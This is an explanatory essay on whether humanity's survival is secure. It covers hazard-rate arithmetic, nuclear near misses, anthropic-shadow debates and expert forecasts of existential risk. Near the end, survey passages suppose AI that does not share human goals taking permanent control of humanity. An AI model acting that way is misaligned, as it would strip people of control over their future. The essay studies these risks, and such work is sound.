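# Is humanity's survival secure, and does the risk of self-destruction change whether past technological choices were right?

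## What it would mean for humanity's survival to be secure

Since 1945 humans have had weapons that might be able to end their civilisation, and perhaps their species. Many people who study such dangers now also worry about other technologies, especially engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. How likely is humanity to destroy itself? And how should the answer affect people's judgment of the decisions, from the first atomic bomb onwards, that created these dangers?

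Whether past technological choices were right depends on whether humanity's survival is secure, because the usual defence of technological progress rests on its large benefits. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), a book on threats to humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, puts life expectancy at 20 to 30 years before the Industrial Revolution and 72 recently. The share of people living on less than two dollars a day has fallen from nineteen in twenty to about one in ten. If the same discoveries also lead to everyone's death, people will still have had those longer and richer lives, but the benefits have to be weighed against the deaths of everybody alive at the end and, on some moral views, the loss of all the generations who would have followed. How much these losses should count depends heavily on how probable such an ending is. A one in a billion chance might not change our judgement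 of the steam engine or the nuclear reactor, but a near certainty might overturn it.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential risk* is the chance of such a catastrophe. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), contains an early version of the idea, in which the outcome must be both global and "terminal", meaning that humanity never recovers. A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade both fail that test, because people could eventually recover. The Black Death fails it too. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says that the plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, without bringing civilisation down.

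The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives reasons why "extinction" is both too broad and too narrow a term for the catastrophes at issue. Some ways for the human species to disappear would not be catastrophic, since humanity cannot outlast the heat death of the universe, and its descendants might evolve into a different species and flourish. Other outcomes would leave people alive but still be about as bad as early extinction. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world.

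The words "never" and "for good" are hard to apply here, because someone living shortly after such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. Except in the case of extinction, people can only judge an existential catastrophe to be more or less probable, even after the event. Not everyone agrees that extinction would be enormously bad, either. Greaves mentions theories on which the absence of future people harms nobody, and the view that other animals would be better off without humans.

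Risks of this kind can be *natural*, like those from asteroids and supervolcanoes, or *anthropogenic*, meaning that they come from human activity. Nuclear war is the standard example of anthropogenic risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural events have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century. Ord believes that anthropogenic risk overtook natural risk with the atomic bomb. But technology also reduces natural risk. Ord argues that without it, asteroids or other natural disasters would eventually end humanity, so a world that had refused all dangerous knowledge would not have been safe forever either.

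### Hazard rates, and two ways for danger to build up

The *hazard rate* is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival up to then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, gives an example for one catastrophe, the irreversible loss of human control over AI. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, it adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11%, because the catastrophe can happen in December only if it hasn't already happened between January and November.

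*State risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that an asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could. *Transition risk* comes from going through a change, such as introducing a new technology, regardless of when it happens. If the first test of a new kind of bomb has some chance of going disastrously wrong, delaying the test by ten years does not by itself change that chance.

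The Forum's entry associates state risk mostly with nature and transition risk mostly with human activity, but the match is loose. Nuclear arsenals are human-made, yet much of their danger is state risk, because each year the missiles stand ready is another year in which someone might launch them.

A single technology can carry both state risk and step risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the state hazard is the danger of having an AI model of a given ability in the world, and the step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Pausing training removes the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but existing models remain dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same split for a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. It assumes that state risk makes up half of the total hazard, a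 share nobody has measured. The split still matters for judging past choices, because delay is a poor remedy for a danger that grows with time but may be harmless or useful when the danger lies in the step itself.

### The arithmetic of lasting

To last a thousand years, humanity has to survive every one of them, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% every year, the chance of surviving any one year is 99.9%, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

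There is a shorter way to the same answer. Add up the hazard over the whole period to get the *cumulative risk*, here 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Then

chance of surviving = e^(−cumulative risk),

where e is the constant 2.718…, so that e^(−1) is again about 37%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this formula with an integral in place of the sum, because in their model the hazard changes continuously, and they run it over all future time. Cumulative risk is not itself a probability. It can be 1, or 5, or infinite, and the larger it is, the lower the chance of lasting survival.

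Ord's own guess for the present century is a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe. Whether anyone can estimate such a thing is a separate matter, but the number shows how the sum works. If every century were as dangerous as that, the chance of surviving ten of them would be 5/6 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 16%. (To use the formula, first turn the probability into a hazard: −ln(5/6) is about 0.182 per century, which gives 1.82 over ten centuries, and e^(−1.82) is 16%.)

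The table applies the same arithmetic to longer periods. Its first four rows assume that the danger never changes.

| Chance of existential catastrophe | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 99.9% | 99% | 32% |
| 1% a century | 90% | 37% | practically nil |
| 0.1% a year | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | practically nil |
| 1 in 6 a century | 16% | 1 in 80 million | practically nil |
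| 1% in the first century, then a tenth less each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |

Any constant hazard, however small, brings the chance of survival down to zero if it lasts long enough. Ord therefore defines *existential security* as a condition in which the hazard rate is low and either stays low or keeps falling, so that long survival is likely. At a steady risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, one-twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed. In Ord's safer example, shown in the last row of the table, the risk falls slightly each century, the cumulative risk never rises much above 0.1, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe stays above 90% indefinitely.

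An endless series of dangers can still leave good odds of survival, as *Survival Strategies* (2008) illustrates with data backups. Suppose a hard drive has only a 50% chance of lasting a year, and the owner of some data adds one more independent copy every year. The owner has a 50% chance of losing the data in the first year, but loses it in the second only if two drives fail, in the third only if three do, and so on. The total risk over the infinite future is about the same as that of relying on a single drive for 1.79 years, which leaves a 29% chance that the data survive forever. This result requires the copies to fail independently. A fire that could destroy every copy at once would add a constant risk to every year.

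The hazard also has to fall fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that survival for ever is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of that initial value in the third, and so on. The hazard approaches zero, but its sum over all centuries is infinite. The chance of survival is about 38% after a million years and 19% after a billion, and it keeps falling towards zero.

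Requiring humanity to survive for ever is demanding, and perhaps unnecessary. Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable for roughly a billion years. Over that span, a constant hazard of one in ten billion a year would leave a 90% chance of survival, which most people would call secure. Even this weaker standard requires a very low annual risk, more than ten thousand times lower than the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set for natural risk alone.

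### Why survival so far and safety today are not enough

Security is a claim about the future path of the hazard, and people easily confuse it with two other things.

Humanity's survival so far is, on its own, only weak evidence that it is secure. Humanity has survived the 81 years since the first atomic explosion, but it would have had about an 86% chance of doing so even if the risk had been one in six per century throughout. Survival to this point is therefore what we should expect in both a fairly safe world and a very dangerous one.

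The other is present safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than it is now, since nobody had nuclear weapons. But that world would not be secure, because people would presumably invent nuclear weapons again and live through the same standoffs a second time.

Humanity's long-term odds can also be good when the present is dangerous, provided the danger is temporary, as believers in a "time of perils" hope. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six chance of catastrophe this century and, if it survives, the falling sequence of risks in the table's last row. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 75%. A world with a steady 1% risk per century is much safer today but has no chance of lasting indefinitely.

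### How the worry arose

Three days after Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing an article about the atomic bomb. According to McMaster University's *The Atomic Bomb* (2019), an annotated edition of the article, he was in the middle of it when news came of the second bomb, on Nagasaki, and he broke off his explanation of atomic physics. The next paragraph begins, "The prospect for the human race is sombre beyond all precedent." Russell went on to describe a war that stops short of extinction but destroys every large city and leaves small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, too poor to make more bombs. The article also touches on whether the science had been a mistake. Russell was tempted to see the bomb as a punishment for prying into nature's secrets, but he rejected this view as "unduly defeatist" because science could also abolish poverty and greatly reduce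 disease.

The hydrogen bomb made the fear more literal because its fallout could spread much further than anyone had supposed. In 1954 the physicist Otto Frisch warned, in a forecast printed by McMaster University (2019), that a major war might make the atmosphere harmful to living things. In July 1955 Russell released a joint warning, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Albert Einstein and nine others. The signatories thought that the world might recover within a few centuries from the loss of everyone in London, New York and Moscow, but that a war with many hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They added that no expert called this certain.

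That same summer the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, widened the subject from weapons to technology as a whole. In his *Fortune* essay "Can We Survive Technology?", he argued that technology was outgrowing a planet of fixed size, and that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to ban only the harmful ones.

Philosophers took up the subject later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war without survivors destroys the whole of a future that might be very long. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who in the 1980s helped work out how smoke from burning cities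 could cause a "nuclear winter", supplied the phrase "time of perils". He attributed the danger to humanity growing powerful without growing correspondingly wise.

Ord adopts that diagnosis in his book but says the book is not a case against technology. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the benefits of technology have far exceeded its everyday risks. His doubt concerns rare and extreme outcomes, because there have been too few generations of rapid progress for anyone to know what the worst event in a century looks like.

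### "Was it good?" and "was it right?"

To judge the past, we have to distinguish whether it was good that something happened from whether it was right to choose it. People often don't distinguish the two in ordinary speech.

The first atomic test, in July 1945, shows that a safe outcome does not prove that a choice was right. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom nevertheless counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the kind of risk that matters for decisions depends on what people know when they decide. Whether the scientists were right to go ahead depends on how good their reasons were for dismissing the worry.

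Greaves gives an opposite case, in which somebody helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent world tyranny. It would have been far better if the stranger had waited at the kerb, yet nobody would say the helper did wrong.

Nuclear weapons and the technologies that came after them are harder to judge than either example, because we have not yet seen all their consequences. Someone who asks today whether it was good that physicists learned to split the atom doesn't know whether humanity will last another fifty years or another billion. The people who chose to build the bomb had to decide based on what they could know in the 1940s. People disagree about whether others should judge them by that standard too.

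## What having survived so far tells us

Humanity has survived the eighty-one years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack, and anyone judging those decisions today has this evidence, which nobody had in the 1940s. It is evidence of safety because a high hazard rate would probably have cut the record short, and the longer the record, the stronger the evidence. After a week without a crash, a new driver has learned almost nothing about whether they will crash once in ten years or once in a hundred, but they would learn much more from fifty years without one.

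### How a long record limits natural risk

Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could be. At a constant risk of one in 87,000 a year, a species would have about a one in ten chance of lasting that long. At one in 14,000 a year, the chance would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is probably below one in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below one in 14,000.

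The figure of one in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use comes from applying the same calculation to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. This limit is tighter but easier to question, because the calculation counts the genus as a single survivor even though several of its species, such as *Homo erectus*, died out.

This method doesn't require a list of hazards, because it covers anything that could have killed our ancestors, from asteroids and eruptions to causes nobody has thought of. The results agree with other evidence. Estimates of the typical extinction rate for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but few, if any, seem able to end the species. People in South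 Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the last two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Stone Age people did not live with nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about the danger of those weapons. The relevant record starts in 1945 and covers 81 years instead of 200,000. Over that period, the one-in-ten limit is 2.8% a year, or about one in 35, which is about 2,500 times higher than the limit on natural risk. For a technology that has existed for ten years, the limit is about 21% a year, and almost everyone would already assume the risk is lower than that.

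Some dangers are partly natural and partly modern. Air travel, for instance, could spread a new disease much further than before. Humanity's long survival still provides a little evidence about these dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if a natural disease now had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if their tightest limit on that risk is right.

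### Eighty years without nuclear war

Even a short record can change what it is reasonable to believe. Suppose that in 1945 someone thought the yearly chance of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 5%, and that eighty years then passed without one. By Bayes's rule, this person should multiply their starting belief in each figure by the chance of eighty years without nuclear war if that figure were correct, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

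| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Belief at the start | Chance of 80 years without one | Belief after 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 92% | 67% |
| 1% | 33% | 45% | 32% |
| 5% | 33% | 2% | 1% |

The record nearly rules out the 5% hazard. It does much less to distinguish the 1% hazard from the 0.1% hazard, because eighty years without a catastrophe are only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. The record would have to run for about 250 years to favour the lower hazard by ten to one. Someone who began with 80% confidence in the 1% hazard and 10% in each of the others would still have 79% confidence in it today.

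Averaged over the three possibilities, the yearly risk falls from 2% at the start to about 0.45% now, which still leaves a 24% chance of nuclear war in the next eighty years. The example assumes that the risk stays constant, though it was surely higher in some years of the Cold War than in others. The record limits only the average risk over the whole period, and the coming decades may be more or less dangerous than that average.

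Nuclear war is also different from extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The hazard of extinction from nuclear war is therefore the hazard of nuclear war multiplied by the share of nuclear wars that would end this way. Eighty years without a nuclear war provide no information about that share.

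The physicist Max Tegmark's *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes a climate simulation in which a full-scale war between the United States and Russia cools much of the world's main farmland by about 20°C for two summers. The amount of smoke and the height it would reach are very uncertain, and mass starvation is not the same as extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 0.1% as an illustrative share of nuclear wars that would cause extinction. Multiplied by the 0.45% average above, this gives an extinction risk of about one in 220,000 a year, roughly four times the tightest limit on natural risk. A share of 1% would make the risk ten times higher, and nothing in the record rules that out.

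### Near misses

The table counts every year without a nuclear war equally, but war came closer in some years than in others. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed that night's events. The submarine surfaced to recharge its batteries, and American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and cannon firing. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, seems to have believed that war had started. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached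 the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Much of this story comes from men who were not on the conning tower to see it. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the night only once, in 1997, and avoided discussing the nuclear weapon or his own part. The accounts differ about the timing. Peace News compared them and found that three officers agree Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was still underwater, and then changed his mind. It adds that he needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire.

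American warning systems produced several false alarms in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to a National Security Archive posting. The warning came from a tape of an exercise. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that earlier false warnings had been easier to doubt, whereas this one matched the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. Three days later the computers produced almost the same false information, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

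In September 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, broke protocol by not passing it to his superiors. Tegmark thinks that without Petrov and Arkhipov there might already have been a global nuclear war.

These incidents could show that the system is fragile or that its safeguards work. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list 13 cases of near use of nuclear weapons between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They stress that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying the rules, which is not a reliable safeguard. They also warn that outsiders know little about incidents in China or North Korea.

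Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, rejects the appeal to luck and argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that nuclear-armed states have been through countless crises, and even wars, without using the weapons again. Gavin thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. Some documents from the time support the sceptics. A White House memo posted by the National Security Archive, about an alert one 14 March during the Carter presidency, reported that officers had sorted out the confusion within five minutes and that procedures had "worked well".

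After the false alarms of 1980, US defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the situation was "very serious". But documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that he also assured Carter that "human safeguards" would keep another false alert from becoming a crisis.

Some rough arithmetic shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Suppose that each of the 13 cases on the Chatham House list had the same chance of ending in nuclear war. If that chance was 50%, the chance of getting through all of them was one in 8,192, so the average risk per incident was probably lower. If it was 10%, the chance of getting through was 25%, which takes no extraordinary luck, and the risk of nuclear war from such incidents would be about 1.6% a year. If it was 1%, the chance of getting through was 88% and the yearly risk about 0.16%. Survival is only three or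 four times as likely in the 1% case as in the 10% case, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. To get stronger evidence, historians would have to establish what would have happened if, say, Petrov had reported the alarm, since his superiors might have doubted it too.

### The anthropic shadow

A catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to notice it, so people can only look back on events that someone survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no observer could find in their own past.

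Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. Suppose that a planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and that its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one and survive it, and 45 lose all their inhabitants. Among the 55 planets with anyone left to study geology, only 5, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Their geologists might estimate the chance of an eruption at about 9% when it is really 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows with the deadliness of the event and becomes infinite for events that nobody can survive. Ćirković and colleagues argue that people should place "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

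The argument mainly concerns natural hazards, such as impacts, eruptions and nearby exploding stars, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth. Astronomers can reduce the supposed bias by counting asteroids directly and watching stars explode in other galaxies. Ćirković and colleagues also apply the argument to physics experiments. Some physicists had reasoned that particle colliders must be safe because natural cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such collisions could have destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to find out, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that colliders are safe.

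Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow also undermines the limit on natural extinction. They assumed that a new species needs time to develop the ability to study its own past, and they varied how long this takes. In their basic model, the limits changed by less than a factor of two, even if the ability was extremely slow to develop on average. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and they would see only a short history behind them.

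The bias becomes severe only if any species would need close to the full 200,000 years to develop science. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Art and advanced tools existed in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing was evidently not fixed.

### Why the shadow may cancel out

The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that no correction is needed. On this view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter that they could not have had different evidence.

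An example about diet shows how this differs from survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose only people who had lived to 100. But if the researcher picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence. The survivors in both groups have the same medical history, but their survival is informative only in the second group, whose members would have been counted even if they had died earlier.

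Thomas builds the main argument from a series of cases, each slightly different from the last:

1. Someone tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. The observed frequency is a good guide to the chance.
2. A dog watches the tosses and, whenever the coin lands heads, has a known chance of barking. As it happens, the dog stays quiet. Once the number of heads is known, the silence adds nothing about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were.
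3. Jill lives on Mars, safe from anything that happens on Earth, and studies the Earth's eruptions. An eruption is like heads, and a fatal eruption is like a bark. She finds some eruptions and no fatal ones, and she too should trust the observed frequency.
4. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything that Jill knows. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past, whereas Jill could have. But they have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

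The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would see if the chance of an eruption were already known to be 50%. Jack has the opposite problem of working out the chance from what the survivors see, and so has to count the survival itself as evidence too.

We can work out the two effects in a small example. Suppose that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and that eleven periods have passed with one eruption, which life survived. Jack compares the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% with the hypothesis that it is one in eleven, the observed frequency.

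- Life would last through all eleven periods with a probability of only 0.14% on the 50% hypothesis, but 39% on the one-in-eleven hypothesis. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Given that life did survive, exactly one eruption has a probability of 39% on the 50% hypothesis and 10% on the one-in-eleven hypothesis. This favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.

Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate by 281 divided by 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses would favour a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a 50% chance by exactly the same ratio, so the deadliness of the eruptions makes no difference to the result. Thomas objects that Ćirković and colleagues attend to the 3.9 and neglect the 281. With a longer record both numbers grow, but the evidence favours the observed frequency more strongly.

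Thomas makes the same criticism of the tests by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who take it as given that humans survived long enough to do science and ask what else the record shows. But if a species needs 200,000 years to develop science and survives that long, its survival is some evidence that extinction is rare. Once this evidence is included, their original limits on the extinction rate need no adjustment.

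### What is still in dispute

Thomas expects some philosophers to object to the step from the dog to Mars, because a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live and a bark doesn't. Someone who knows the general facts about the world but not which person they are has a one in 10 chance of being any particular person if the world contains 10 people, and a one in 100 chance if it contains 100. Learning who they are therefore favours the smaller population by ten to one. If people should match their beliefs to known chances before they learn who they are, those beliefs may no longer match afterwards, and the comparison with an ordinary coin then fails.

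Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, when they know who they are, and shouldn't worry much about what follows in the bizarre imagined situation. That seems sensible, since otherwise an ordinary coin toss would be hard to reason about whenever its result affected the size of the future population. But it means choosing one principle over another, and philosophers who study such puzzles have not agreed on which to choose.

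In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) defends the shadow and draws a more worrying conclusion from it. If the Earth has escaped disaster by luck, some catastrophe may be long overdue, like the bursting of an overfilled balloon, and a small human action could set it off. Turchin's main example is a sudden runaway warming of the climate. The argument depends on a strong shadow, so it is much weaker if Thomas is right. Part of it still holds, however, because the natural record doesn't cover human actions that have no precedent in nature.

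The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who would remember them. If one nuclear war in a thousand killed everyone, the correction that Ćirković and colleagues propose would change the estimated chance of war by about 0.1% of its value. The correction would matter far more for a technology that was sure to kill everyone if it failed. But if such a technology were only a few years old, its safe record would be weak evidence even without an anthropic shadow.

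The *doomsday argument* is an attempt to predict humanity's end from an even simpler fact, the number of people born so far. Suppose that number is about 100 billion. If 200 billion people will ever live, someone alive today is around the middle of the sequence, but if the total will be 200 trillion, they are among the first 0.05%. Being so early would be surprising, so the argument favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. The best-known objection is that a person is also 1,000 times more likely to exist in a world with 1,000 times as many people, which cancels the effect exactly. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, finds this unsatisfying because it would lead most people who ever live to believe that they came unusually early. Simpson's version of the argument allows for many inhabited planets of different sizes and gives a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, or 18%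 over a century. Under Thomas's rule about known chances, the argument fails at the start because a person's place among all humans cannot override what is known about the hazards. Even if Simpson is right, the 0.2% comes from counting births and would be much the same if nobody had ever built nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether building them made the end more likely.

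## What estimates of the chance of self-destruction are worth

Humanity's survival so far tightly limits how high natural risk could be, but it hardly limits how high the risk from new weapons and machines could be. Estimates of those newer dangers have to rely on people's judgment, and for artificial intelligence alone they range from well under 1% to near certainty.

### The probability of something that can happen only once

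A 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction is a *degree of belief*. Whoever gives it thinks extinction is as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Humanity has only one future, so the figure can't be a frequency like a coin's 50% chance of landing heads, which means that about half of a long series of tosses will come up heads.

Degrees of belief still have to follow the rules of probability. It is inconsistent to give extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and a 5% chance by 2100, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Extinction also can't be more likely than a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, since extinction would be such a disaster. New evidence should change beliefs according to Bayes's rule, as in the example of eighty years without nuclear war.

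A person can follow all these rules and still be badly wrong. With ordinary forecasts, the results eventually show this. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, about 20 of them should happen, and if 60 do, the forecaster's judgment is poor. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built much of his research on this check, which requires a measurable event and a deadline. As Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)*, waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory test when the prediction is the death of all humans. ("P(doom)" is the AI industry's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

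Survival would not do much to show which estimate was right either. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and humanity reaches 2100. The first thought survival 99% likely and the second 90%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make the related point in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

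### Ord's guess and the 2022 tournament

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century, published in 2020, combines guesses about separate dangers. The largest is about 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human goals. He gives engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers 1 in 30 each, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. These are chances of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction.

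Ord warned that any of his guesses could easily be three times too high or too low. Dividing or multiplying the AI guess alone by three would move the total to about 10% or 35%. In a 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but people still mostly quote the book's total of one in six.

One person's guess may reflect that person's temperament, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, collected many. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They competed in teams for cash prizes, though no prize could reward a correct forecast of extinction. *Results from the Existential Risk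 Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers also rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included cases with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. In each row for a single cause, the experts are specialists in that danger.

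| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity gives a rough idea of how often the group expects such a catastrophe to kill everyone. For nuclear weapons, the result is about one in fifty for the superforecasters and one in fifteen for the experts. For AI, it is about one in five for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times more likely to kill everyone, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe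 is a poor substitute for an estimate of the chance of extinction.

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the groups together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters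 had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Both groups had also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity.

The AI results support the experts' view of how fast the technology would advance, but they are not a strong reason to trust the experts on extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Typical individuals from either group also failed to beat a simple formula that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer group medians to the views of any one famous person.

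The superforecasters' low figure for AI nevertheless looks out of date by their own reasoning. They finished forecasting a month before ChatGPT was released, and they said their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI would more than quadruple, from 0.38% to at least 1.5%, if they knew that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Even 1.5% is only half of the experts' figure.

### Surveys and panels since then

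The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers, and their median estimate was at least 5% under each of four wordings of the question. It ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

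These figures cover more than extinction. AI Impacts also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and its general question had no deadline. A researcher who expects machines to take permanent control two centuries from now, without anyone being killed, could reasonably answer 90%.

Wording can also change answers greatly. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds by 2098. If similar questions about technology produce answers 56 years apart, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction deserves little weight.

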